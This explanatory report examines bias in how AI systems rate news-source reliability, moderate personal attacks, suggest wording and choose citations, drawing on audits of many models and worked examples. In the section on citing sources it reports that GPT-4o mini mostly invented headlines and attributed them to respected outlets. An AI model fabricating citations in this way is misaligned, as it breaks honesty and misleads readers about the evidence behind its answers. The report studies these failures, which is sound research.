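# Bias and cultural variation in AI judgements of reliable sources, personal attacks and constructive feedback

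## The three judgements and what bias in them means

AI systems now do much of the sorting that determines which writing people see. They choose which publishers a search answer draws on, which opinions go into a summary, and which comments to remove for breaking a site's rules. People disagree about how to make these choices, often along political or cultural lines, so a system that makes them has to follow somebody's standard, even if its makers never wrote one down. The usual word for what can go wrong, "bias", covers several faults, and a system can have one without the others.

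An invented example illustrates the judgements. A town council wants to build 400 homes on a field at the edge of town, and residents argue about the plan in a 600-comment thread on the town's online forum. The forum runs an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. When a resident asks whether the homes will make flooding worse, the agent's reply links to the council's drainage report and a regional newspaper, but not to a residents' association blog with ten years of photographs of the field under water. Its summary of the thread for newcomers covers traffic, flooding and rents but leaves out five people who object because a travelling fair has always used the field. The agent hides the comment "The councillor is lying about the traffic figures, and she knows it", but leaves up "Anyone against this just hates young families". When somebody is about to post "This plan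 is rubbish", it suggests "I have some concerns about this plan" instead.

The agent has made three judgements here: which sources are reliable, which opinions a summary may omit, and what counts as an attack or as constructive criticism. Hiding and rewording both involve the third judgement, since each depends on where useful criticism turns into hostility. A personal attack is a remark aimed at a person instead of at what the person said or did, though people disagree about where it begins. For example, "lying about the traffic figures" could be read as an attack on the councillor or as criticism of her conduct. Constructive feedback is criticism meant to help the recipient improve something.

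The judgements also affect one another. If the agent treats the blog as unreliable, the flooding objection looks weaker and may get less space in the summary. If the agent summarises only the visible comments, the summary also leaves out any comments the agent has hidden.

### Who makes these judgements now, and who made them before

Most people meet them in search. Google said that AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Google's AI Mode goes further. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it splits one question into many related searches and writes a single answer with links instead of giving a ranked list. Chow (2026), in *How Google Is Quietly Turning Millions of People Into AI Users*, sees major consequences for publishers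 that depend on visits to their sites. The polling organisation Pew found that people clicked on ordinary results less often when an AI summary appeared, though, as EconoTimes notes, it did not establish that the summaries were the cause.

Content moderation has shifted quickly to AI. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that, by June 2026, AI did about half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (RedUSERS, 2026) reports that Meta aims to raise this to 90% of content within the year.

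Governments have also started to delegate work to AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to official consultations by theme. It sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. By July 2026 the tool had a waiting list, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for a full rollout across departments.

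Writing help is the least visible case. Remesh, a platform for large group discussions, already suggests better wordings for organisers' questions to participants. In *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) expect similar tools to coach people before they post, for instance to use a politer tone.

People made all these judgements before AI systems did, and many still do. Wikipedia's editors have written theirs down in unusual detail. They want sources with a reputation for checking facts. Since 2018, editors of the English edition have kept a public list that grades often-disputed publishers from generally reliable to blacklisted, based on public archived debates. (Expert rating services now grade publishers too.) Editors of other language editions judge sources differently. Those of the Persian Wikipedia, for example, rely heavily on Iranian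 state media. To avoid personal attacks, Wikipedia's editors ask one another to comment on the content, not the contributor.

On omission, their rule is to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and generally to leave out the views of tiny minorities. The number of ordinary people who hold a view does not count. Under that rule, the forum summary would leave out the travelling fair, because no newspaper or official report mentions it. If space were divided by number of comments instead, the fair would get less than 1%, because only 5 of the 600 comments raise it. A council that wanted to know every separate objection would need to see it listed beside the others. Goldberg and colleagues ask designers to make sure that AI syntheses represent viewpoints "equally or proportionally", but these are different requirements, and designers have to choose between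 them.

Volunteer moderators are the other precedent. On sites such as Reddit and Discord, paid reviewers enforce rules for the whole platform, while volunteers set and enforce the rules of each group. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a disability group that forbids unsolicited advice, a rule its members value there but don't expect elsewhere. They also compare a work meeting with a bachelor party in the same city, where the same laws apply but people have different ideas of how to behave. Members of a single group can also disagree, as in 2020, when several prominent Facebook groups for mothers split between members who wanted to discuss politics and members who did not.

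### Where a standard enters a system

Volunteers can usually say where their rules came from. With an AI system this is harder, because a standard can enter at five points, and often at several of them together:

- Training text is the large body of writing from which a model learns language. Where one way of speaking dominates that writing, the model's suggestions lean towards it. Goldberg and colleagues warn that AI writing advice can favour the styles that language models represent best and so put underrepresented groups at a disadvantage.
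- Human ratings come in when developers train the model further on people's verdicts. Annotators, people paid or recruited to label texts, mark which answer is better or which comment is an attack. Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before it moved to a model of its own, which it trained on the decisions of human moderators, as RedUSERS reports. A habit that those moderators shared is likely to turn up in the model.
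- The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which users usually never see. The forum's owner might write "keep the tone friendly" and leave it at that.
- Memory consists of facts about a user that an agent stores and feeds into later answers. If one resident has mentioned being a tenant, the agent may lead with rents the next time, while a neighbour who asks the same question hears about traffic first.
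- Retrieved documents are the pages that the agent looks up when a question comes in. The search engine's ranking has already narrowed the field before the model writes a word, and the flood photographs may be missing simply because no search returned them.

Consult shows that instructions alone can shape a model's judgements. Its developers wrote a chain of prompts and did no further training on the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the tool's official transparency record from DSIT. One prompt sorts replies into agreement and disagreement, another draws out themes, and a later one rewrites any theme that contains approval or disapproval into neutral wording. Whoever wrote that last prompt decided what "neutral" means, although the civil servants who use the tool can edit its results.

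An operator can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon but can do little about the training text. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's account of a 2025 symposium in Oxford, notes that agents inherit the biases of the models beneath them and the difficulty of explaining those models' outputs. A resident whose comment disappears therefore cannot tell whether the cause was the owner's instruction, a moderator's old habit or something in the training text.

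### Errors and disagreements over values

Some wrong judgements are plain errors by the judge's own standard, which the judge would take back after rereading the text alongside the rule. If the forum's agent hid a comment that quoted an insult in order to object to it, nearly everyone, whatever their politics, would call that a mistake. But residents will disagree about the comment on the lying councillor even after rereading it. Some will see a personal attack and others a legitimate charge against an official, because their values differ on how much protection officials should have from harsh words.

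To test Consult, DSIT had two policy advisers each label 200 replies to each of three consultation questions. A senior adviser then gave what they felt were the correct answers, which served as the reference standard (the human or expert judgements against which testers score an AI). The two advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a reply or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 responses, or about 2.5%. They agreed with each other about themes only 62% of the time, so procedural errors were too rare to explain how often they disagreed.

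Differences in values don't necessarily explain all of the remaining disagreement. Some replies are ambiguous, and the measure counted overlapping but not identical sets of themes as disagreement. Still, agreement fell as the task required more interpretation. The AI matched the senior adviser about 95% of the time on whether a reply answered the question, about 85% on whether it supported the proposal, and 62% on themes, compared with 70% to 73% on themes for the two human labellers.

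Consult compared more favourably in the water review. The UK government reported that it agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But a high score is easier to get on the first measure, because a labeller who copied one group would score 100%. The notes to the government's release give a fairer measure, the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a labeller's themes that the other side also chose) and recall (the share of the other side's themes that the labeller found), and 1 is a perfect match. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other, so it agreed with each group more closely than they agreed with one another. This doesn't show that Consult was right, and where two sets of experts differ this much there may be no single right answer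 to score against.

How much this matters depends on what the sorting is for. In an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation, experts also read every reply. Government Transformation's *Government trials AI to cut £20m Consultation costs and save 75,000 workdays* reports that differences between Consult and the human reviewer barely changed the ranking of themes. That is reassuring for large themes but much less so for the travelling fair, because if the tool files three of those five comments under "leisure facilities", the objection almost disappears from the results.

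Choosing which kind of error to prefer is also a choice of values. Consult marked replies as relevant more readily than the human labellers did, and DSIT considers this the better way to err, since wrongly discarding a reply does more harm than keeping a useless one. The forum's owner faces the same kind of choice, because a stricter agent will mark more acceptable comments as attacks (false positives) and a laxer one will leave more real attacks in place.

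### Three meanings of bias

Bias can mean that errors fall unequally on different groups. Even if everyone on the forum accepted the rule against insults, the agent would be biased in this sense if it wrongly hid 2 in every 100 acceptable comments by native English speakers but 8 in every 100 by residents who learned English as adults. Something like this may be happening at Meta. Drawing on reporting by the Guardian, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta staff complained that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta answered that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations.

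Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10 posts in 100 wrong in every language, and nine posts in ten are in English. A system that gets 8 in 100 wrong in English and 15 in 100 wrong in other languages would make 8.7 mistakes per 100 posts overall. That is 13% fewer than the human reviewers make, but speakers of other languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. These figures are made up, and the staff complaints are anecdotes. But Meta would have to publish error rates by language to answer the complaints, because an overall average doesn't show how mistakes are distributed.

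Bias can also mean treating matched cases differently. A tester changes one detail of a comment and holds the rest constant. If the agent hides "The residents' association is lining its pockets" and leaves up "The developers are lining their pockets", it has treated the two sides differently. The tester does not need to know whether either comment deserves to stay, which makes the method attractive. Its weakness is that people can dispute whether the cases match. Somebody will object that developers stand to make money from the scheme and a residents' association does not, so the two accusations were never equivalent.

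Bias can also mean applying one community's norm where several are defensible. Part of the town may regard blunt speech as honest and "I have some concerns" as evasive, while others may hear "This plan is rubbish" as an insult to the people who drew it up. Neither group is mistaken. An agent that always suggests the milder wording sides with the second group, even if nobody intended it to.

An agent can have one of these faults without the other. If it hides every comment that contains a certain swear word, regardless of who writes it or whom it targets, it treats matched cases identically. But if one group of residents uses the word among friends without malice, nearly all the wrongly hidden comments will be theirs. An agent can also treat the two sides differently and still have equal error rates. It might let supporters but not opponents call someone a liar, yet wrongly hide 5 of 100 acceptable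 comments from each side, because it hides supporters' comments for sarcasm and opponents' for the word "liar".

An agent could also pass both tests and still impose one group's norm. Suppose it hides every accusation of dishonesty, no matter who is accused, and agrees perfectly with its annotators' labels for every group in town. If all the annotators thought such accusations were unacceptable, the error rate is zero because of who did the labelling. Residents who think the whole point of a public forum is to call out dishonest officials would object, but the scores would not reflect their objection. To detect this kind of bias, a tester has to collect labels from more than one community and see where they disagree.

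Measured bias is a systematic difference, found by testing, in how a system treats comparable cases. Perceived bias is the belief among users or critics that a system favours one side, whether or not tests support that belief. Residents who object to the annotators' norm may well call the agent biased, and its owner may reply, with sound figures, that it is not.

Following each community's own norm does not remove the difficulty. If the forum has separate boards for the blunt speakers and their neighbours, an agent that respects both boards' norms will hide a sentence on one that it leaves up on the other. A tester will record this as unequal treatment unless they count the board as part of the case. Goldberg and colleagues, who favour giving communities more control over moderation and participants a way to appeal, describe a real example of this tension. The Reddit group r/BlackPeopleTwitter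 verifies members' race as part of its moderation, which could look exclusionary as a rule for the whole platform.

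## How models rate the reliability of a news source

The forum's agent passed over the residents' blog without giving it a score. To study this kind of judgement, researchers ask a model for an explicit reliability rating, a score or label for how far readers can trust a publisher to be accurate. They then compare it with ratings from human experts. In the two largest audits, most models rated left-leaning American outlets higher, or right-leaning ones lower, than the experts did. That result also depends on the experts' ratings, which people dispute too.

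### From a web address to a score

In the simplest version of the task, the model is given only a web address. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, told each model that it was an assistant for judging websites. They asked it to rate a site's credibility from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high) with a short explanation, or to answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The model could not open the site, so its answer had to come from associations learned in training between the outlet's name and what people have written about it.

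All nine models in the audit rated reuters.com at least 0.9, with nearly identical explanations that it is a well-established and reputable agency. They did worse on aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models mistook it for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address ends in .org, and rated it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth attributed it to an American Lebanese Democratic Federation and gave it 0.7. Only three returned −1. The mistaken explanations were as fluent as the ones for Reuters, so a user who sees only a score and a reason can't tell whether the model has identified the right organisation.

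Other set-ups give the model more information or ask for a different kind of answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) includes a prompt that names two outlets and asks the model to rank them by journalistic standards. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) supplied the text of each outlet's homepage and asked the model to classify the outlet as reliable or unreliable, give keywords to justify that verdict, and identify the outlet's political orientation.

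Most of the models' agreement with experts remained when Loru and colleagues removed the homepage and gave the models only the outlet's web address. The F1 score against the experts, which is the measure of overlap from the Consult figures, fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.79 to 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

### Nine models and 7,523 sources

The 2025 version of Yang and Menczer's paper, which first appeared in 2023, tests models from 2024: four from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two Google Gemini models. The reference standard is a list that Lin and colleagues (2023) built by combining six sets of expert ratings. Yang and Menczer removed outlets that had shut down by keeping only the 7,523 websites on the list that also appeared in a ranking of the most visited sites.

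Yang and Menczer compared raters by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the outlets in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. On the 3,077 sources that all nine models rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and experts. They suspect that the models agree because they were trained on much the same text. If so, asking a second company's chatbot about an outlet adds much less than asking a second person. The older GPT-3.5 also scored 0.50 against the experts, so newer models were, on average, no closer to the experts' ratings.

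Within each company's range, larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones more often rated them and got basic facts wrong, such as who runs the site. The residents' blog will therefore get either no rating or a guess.

Yang and Menczer compared ratings of 2,683 sources with a known political leaning in the United States. An earlier study had determined the leanings by matching Twitter accounts to voter registrations and examining which sources each party's voters shared. A "left-leaning" outlet is therefore one that Democrats share more than Republicans do, regardless of its content. When given no political instruction, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets higher, relative to expert ratings, than right-leaning ones. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no statistically significant difference, although the paper's abstract reports the difference for all the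 models.

The audit then added one sentence to the system prompt telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. The Republican role tilted all nine models towards right-leaning outlets, and the Democratic role tilted every model except o1-mini the other way. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant tilt and four kept a milder liberal one. This is a large effect for a sentence that users would normally never see. An agent that has stored a user's party in memory might shift in the same way, though the audit did not test that.

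Yang and Menczer also tried to cancel out the partisan tilts by averaging each model's ratings as a Democrat and as a Republican, with or without its ratings as an Independent. Pennycook and Rand (2019) had found that Americans' ratings of news sources followed their politics, but that the combined ratings of both sides came close to the experts'. Averaging a model's ratings was usually more accurate than either partisan role alone, but not clearly more accurate than the Independent role alone. The three-role average was the most accurate option for four models and the Independent role for another four, by small margins. One likely reason averaging did not help more is that real Democrats and Republicans know different things about different outlets, so their mistakes partly offset each other, whereas a model uses the same knowledge in every role.

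### Homepages, keywords and human volunteers

In a study published in October 2025, Loru and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 2,286 English-language outlets. The newest model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They compared the models' ratings mainly with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

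The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it distrusts. They did worse on the outlets it trusts, with GPT-4o mini calling 32% of them unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models also often matched over 90% of the ratings at the top and bottom of the scale used by the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called at least three quarters of its medium-credibility outlets unreliable. A yes-or-no verdict can't show that an outlet is mostly accurate but sometimes careless.

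Among the outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models wrongly marked down right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this happens because the training text links right-wing vocabulary with conspiracy theories and misinformation, so the models mark down legitimate conservative journalism that uses similar language. They don't attribute it to a partisan preference. However, the researchers drew equal numbers of outlets from each political group but matched them only on the label "reliable", not on NewsGuard's underlying score. If the right-leaning outlets tended to pass by a smaller margin, some of the extra errors would be due to the difficulty of judging borderline cases.

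The keywords fit the explanation by resemblance. For reliable outlets the models gave words about neutrality and transparency, and two of them relied on "local news". For unreliable outlets they gave "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that only summarised an outlet's content overlapped heavily between the two groups, so the groups differed less in subject than in presentation. Loru and colleagues also report that right-leaning keywords clustered around unreliable outlets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they scored a keyword's politics by averaging the orientation of the outlets it appeared with. A model that rates right-leaning outlets as less reliable will therefore produce right-leaning keywords for unreliable outlets almost automatically.

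Fifty Italian volunteers with no training in assessing sources then did the same task. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, browsed six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and gave a verdict. A chain of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the volunteers' verdicts had no real relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard calls unreliable, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because they also rejected many of the reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted.

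The agents and the volunteers both put factual accuracy first, although nobody can verify it for six websites in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. After that, the agents gave more weight to openness about ownership, while the volunteers cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. NewsGuard also grades sites on ownership, so some of the agents' closer agreement with NewsGuard may come from sharing its priorities rather than from better judging whether the articles were true.

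### Newer audits

Both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer work has mostly tried to separate the effect of an outlet's name from that of its content. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, screenshots of neutral news articles with only the masthead changed. They asked whether this was a credible news source and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". Converted to odds, their figures are about 550 to 1 for "yes" under the New York Times masthead and about 100 to 1 against it under the National Enquirer's, for the same articles.

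The resulting order of eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's. With so few outlets the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 1.00. All eight are also famous, which makes this a much easier test than Yang and Menczer's, which covered thousands of sites. The model still ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, while MBFC ranks the Mirror higher. Across seven models, the larger ones tended to space the outlets further apart and match the accepted order more closely.

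Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the same facts. The publisher's name affected the rating about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. They treat this as a failure, which it is for a reader who wants to know whether an article is reliable. But they asked about the source, and a person could sensibly answer that by looking at the publisher's name. Source preference means favouring information because of its named publisher when the content is the same, and it matters more when an agent is choosing what to cite.

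In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) instead withheld the site's name. Their system, built on Llama 3.3, judges a site's articles one by one and gives recent ones more weight. It matched MBFC's five-level grade for factual reporting on 95% of 300 sites. A method that relied on a model's prior knowledge of the sites matched the grade on 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 sites that had appeared only after the models' release.

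A system like this would judge the residents' blog more fairly, since nobody has written about the blog and its articles are the only evidence available. But the system still relies on trusting other sources. It checks each article against pages it finds through Google, so Google's ranking affects which claims it counts as true. The 95% is its rate of agreement with MBFC, which it learned from.

None of these papers tests the models most people use in December 2026. Liao and Cao's results suggest that larger models follow reputation more closely, while Yang and Menczer found that larger models were not consistently more accurate or less politically slanted. The political slant of current flagship models may well differ in size and direction from what these papers found.

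### Working out a bias score

A model could rate left-leaning outlets higher on average without being biased, because those outlets might be more accurate. Yang and Menczer therefore calculate a bias score for each outlet by subtracting the experts' rating from the model's rating. They measure the model's political lean as the difference between the scores of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

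Take an invented case with one outlet on each side and two expert lists, A and B.

| | Model | List A | Bias score with A | List B | Bias score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left outlet | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right outlet | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Left minus right | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |

Against list A, the model rates the left outlet 0.10 too high and the right outlet 0.10 too low, a gap of 0.20. Against list B, the same ratings show no gap. As the bottom row shows, the gap is the difference between the model's scores for the two outlets minus the difference between the experts' scores (0.25 − 0.05 with list A, 0.25 − 0.25 with list B). The gap therefore depends on how far apart a list places left and right, which partisans dispute. Lowering every score on a list by the same amount would not change it.

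So a bias score measures disagreement between a model and a list. Treating it as the model's bias assumes that the gap between the list's ratings of the two sides is correct. A critic who thinks list A rates the right-leaning outlet too generously could attribute the same 0.20 to bias in the list.

Subtraction can also produce an apparent political lean when a model only spreads its ratings more widely than the experts do. Suppose experts give left-leaning outlets 0.70 on average and right-leaning ones 0.60, and a model keeps every outlet in the experts' order but spreads its ratings 50% more widely. The model's averages will be 0.15 apart, and subtracting the experts' gap of 0.10 will leave an apparent lean of 0.05 to the left. The experts in Yang and Menczer's data do rate left-leaning sources higher, so a wider spread could account for part of the reported lean. If the models bunched their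 ratings together instead, the true lean would be larger than reported. Rescaling the ratings before subtracting would help to distinguish a political lean from a difference in spread.

### The expert lists and their critics

NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) notes that these scores rest on evaluations by professional journalists. The journalists consider accuracy, editorial standards, correction policies and openness about ownership. Most of these criteria concern a site's conduct, so a site can lose points for hiding its owner even if its articles are true.

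Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives each outlet several labels and combines them. Its entries on two Bangladeshi websites show how much the ratings depend on the rater's judgement. MBFC's *BDNews24* places the site slightly left of centre and rates its factual reporting as mixed and its credibility as low, citing poor sourcing and pro-government propaganda. MBFC's *JagoNews24* gives that site almost the same political position and also notes a pro-government lean, but calls the lean mild and rates the reporting as mostly factual and the credibility as high. MBFC's published method bases the credibility rating on factual accuracy, bias, and traffic or longevity, which puts an accurate outlet at a disadvantage if it is new and has strong opinions.

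Wikipedia's list of disputed sources works more like case law, because past arguments between editors settle each grade instead of a set formula.

In the United States, the loudest objections come from the right. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to four large technology companies, accusing them of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and asking about their use of NewsGuard. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical. In 2025 Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, called for the site to abolish its source blacklists, arguing that they shut out much of the conservative press. Concerns about fact-checking extend beyond American politics. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how partisan and state-aligned bodies have adopted fact-checking for their own ends, with authoritarian governments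 increasingly active.

Researchers who use the ratings can fairly reply that independent sets largely agree. Lin and colleagues compared six sets, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, and found high consistency. Pennycook and Rand similarly found that ordinary Americans of both parties, taken together, ranked outlets much as the experts did. This agreement would be hard to explain if the ratings mainly reflected one side's politics.

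However, this reply is weaker than it seems. Lists A and B in the table above rank the two outlets in the same order, yet one yields a gap of 0.20 and the other yields none. High correlation across thousands of sites mostly reflects the easy distinction between news agencies and hoax sites. Raters can still disagree about the middle of the scale, where the models also had the most trouble. The raters also come from similar professions and may share blind spots. Auditors could test how much this matters by computing the bias score separately for each of the six sets. If a lean appeared with all six, it would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

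### The circularity argument

A more basic problem remains even if every rater is honest. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, calls it a "vicious justificatory circle". To know whether the items a system flags are misinformation, developers need to know that the flagging process is reliable, but to know that, they need to know that the items are misinformation. The same argument applies to ratings of news outlets. A model's ratings look trustworthy because they match NewsGuard's, and NewsGuard's look trustworthy because they single out the outlets that deserve it, which is what the ratings were meant to establish.

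Williams thinks that deferring to experts, the natural solution, fails because choosing the right experts is not much easier than finding the truth. Experts may agree because each followed the evidence, or because doubters went along for practical reasons, and computer scientists can't easily tell which has happened. An apparent consensus may also exclude dissenters. The scientific facts least likely to be overturned, such as DNA's double-helix structure, settle few political arguments.

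This circularity is less serious for the parts of a rating that people can check without relying on the rater. Anyone can see whether a site names its owner, or whether it corrected a story that a court later contradicted, so they can catch a rater's mistakes on these points. They can't check a charge of bias by omission in the same way. To make that charge, as MBFC did against BDNews24, a rater needs a view of what the outlet ought to have covered. The circularity is most serious for judgements like this, which are also the ones on which political camps differ most.

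*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* prefers a remedy in which many human intermediaries challenge one another in public, with AI as one participant and not the referee. This should expose more errors, but readers would still have to decide which intermediary to believe. They would face the same circular problem as the experts, with less time and training.

### Bangladesh, Germany and the political camps

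Most of this evidence comes from the United States or other English-speaking countries. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated Yang and Menczer's design with nine models and Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. Average agreement was close to the American figures, at 0.72 among the models and 0.45 between models and human raters. They report that six of the nine models favoured outlets linked to the Awami League, the party that governed until August 2024, giving them credibility scores about 1.5 times as high as outlets linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP).

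The party result is weakly supported. The human standard came from 32 people in journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29. By majority vote, they called 19 of the 20 outlets independent and linked the other, Prothom Alo, to the Awami League. Since they linked no outlet to the BNP, the comparison between parties appears to rest on the models' own party labels. It would then show that a model that links an outlet to the Awami League also tends to rate it higher. That relates two of the model's own answers without showing that either departs from an outside standard.

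Still, a lean towards the former governing party would not be surprising. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites studies finding that Bangla news tends to frame events in the ruling party's favour, and models trained on that coverage could pick up the good reputation that outlets friendly to the party had. Testing this would take a larger panel that included supporters of both parties.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, with prompts in English and German. It compared the ratings with MBFC's grades for factual reporting and with surveys that report each political camp's opinion separately. The figures below are rank correlations, given as a range where the three models differ.

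| Whose ratings | Match with the models | Match with MBFC |
|---|---|---|
| United States: MBFC | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Germany: MBFC | 0.86 to 0.93 | – |
| Liberal left | 0.45 to 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Conservative right | 0.20 to 0.51 | 0.40 |
| People who reject mainstream media | 0.17 to 0.43 | −0.08 |

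The models' ratings were far closer to MBFC's grades than to any group's trust ratings. Republicans tended to put more trust in outlets that MBFC graded lower, though the correlation (−0.47 across 27 outlets) falls just short of statistical significance. In Germany, the sharpest divide was between people who reject mainstream media and everyone else, which a left-right comparison alone would have missed.

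Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning because their ratings are close to the experts', which happen to be closer to the left's. The American columns are consistent with this, since MBFC matches Democrats better than any of the models does. But this can't fully explain the lean in Yang and Menczer's audit, because the bias score already subtracts the experts' ratings. A model that merely repeated its expert list would show no lean. Either those models lean left beyond what the experts' ratings explain, or the stretching of ratings described earlier produced the lean. Wenzel Neves and colleagues did find that their models' ratings were more spread out than MBFC's.

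In the row for Independents, all three models score lower than the other figures should allow. If a model's order matches MBFC's at 0.80 or more, and MBFC's matches the Independents' at 0.77, then the model's order must match the Independents' at 0.23 or more, but none of the models reaches 0.23. The most likely explanation is that the models did not have one fixed order. The researchers adapted each prompt to the scale of the human ratings it would be compared with, so they asked about factual reporting in one case and trustworthiness in the other. Some of the difference between the models and the public may therefore come from the wording of the question.

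MBFC is also an awkward benchmark for Germany, because its left-right scale was built mainly for American politics, and Germany has several parties and different ideas of where the centre lies. Its ratings may also have been in the models' training text. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, mentioned MBFC or another of the study's rating sources in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. Mixtral, the third model, never did, but it matched MBFC about as well, so it may still have memorised the ratings. Outlets founded after a model's training ended, like the 30 new sites that Eldifrawi and colleagues collected, would make a better test, because no rating of them could have been in the training text.

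## How AI agents choose which sources to cite

A reliability rating affects what people read only if it influences which sources an agent cites. An agent chooses its citations in several steps, and it can see the publishers' names at nearly all of them.

When a resident asks the forum's agent about flooding, the agent writes a search query, opens and reads some of the results, and writes an answer with links. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) copied the format of widely used agent search tools, which give a title, a web address and a short excerpt for each result. Hagar's excerpts were the first 40 words of each article. With so little text, the publisher's name is much of the information the agent has when it decides which pages to open. The name can matter again if two pages disagree, or if several pages support the same sentence and the agent links to only one.

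Models without a search tool could choose sources only by name. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, gave three small models from 2024 a list of ten American and British outlets and asked them to support or refute political claims with headlines from those outlets. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN. A news search found no similar headline for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 complete citations, so the model was mostly inventing articles and attributing them to respected outlets. Search tools have made this failure much easier to avoid, but an agent still has to choose among real articles.

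### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, by Khan and colleagues, measured source preference in February 2026 in twelve models, most of them small, from six developers. ChatGPT wrote pairs of short news stories. Both stories in a pair described the same event, such as a Chicago concert that ended early because of rain, in different words. The researchers attached an outlet's name to each story and asked a model, in the role of a news editor, which one it would publish based on journalistic standards. They rotated the names and the order of the stories. An outlet's score is the share of its comparisons it won, so every outlet would score about 50% if names made no difference.

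The outlets' scores from GPT-4.1 mini had a standard deviation of 18 points, so outlets commonly won two-thirds, or only one-third, of their comparisons on the same set of stories. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar spread of 19 points. A DeepSeek model built on the same base model as Llama had a spread of only 4 points, so later training can evidently strengthen or weaken the preference. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in much the same order.

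Familiarity alone doesn't explain that ranking. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appear alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appears with the phrase more often than CNN or the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high.

The researchers also asked the models to rank pairs of outlets with no stories attached. GPT-4.1 mini's spread rose to 29 points, about what a model would produce if it always followed one fixed ranking. These stated preferences matched the choices between stories much better in some models than in others, and sometimes contradicted them. When the prompt gave follower counts instead of names, GPT-4.1 mini favoured the smaller account if asked directly and the larger one if the counts came with stories. The ratings that models give without searching are therefore an uncertain guide to what they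 will cite.

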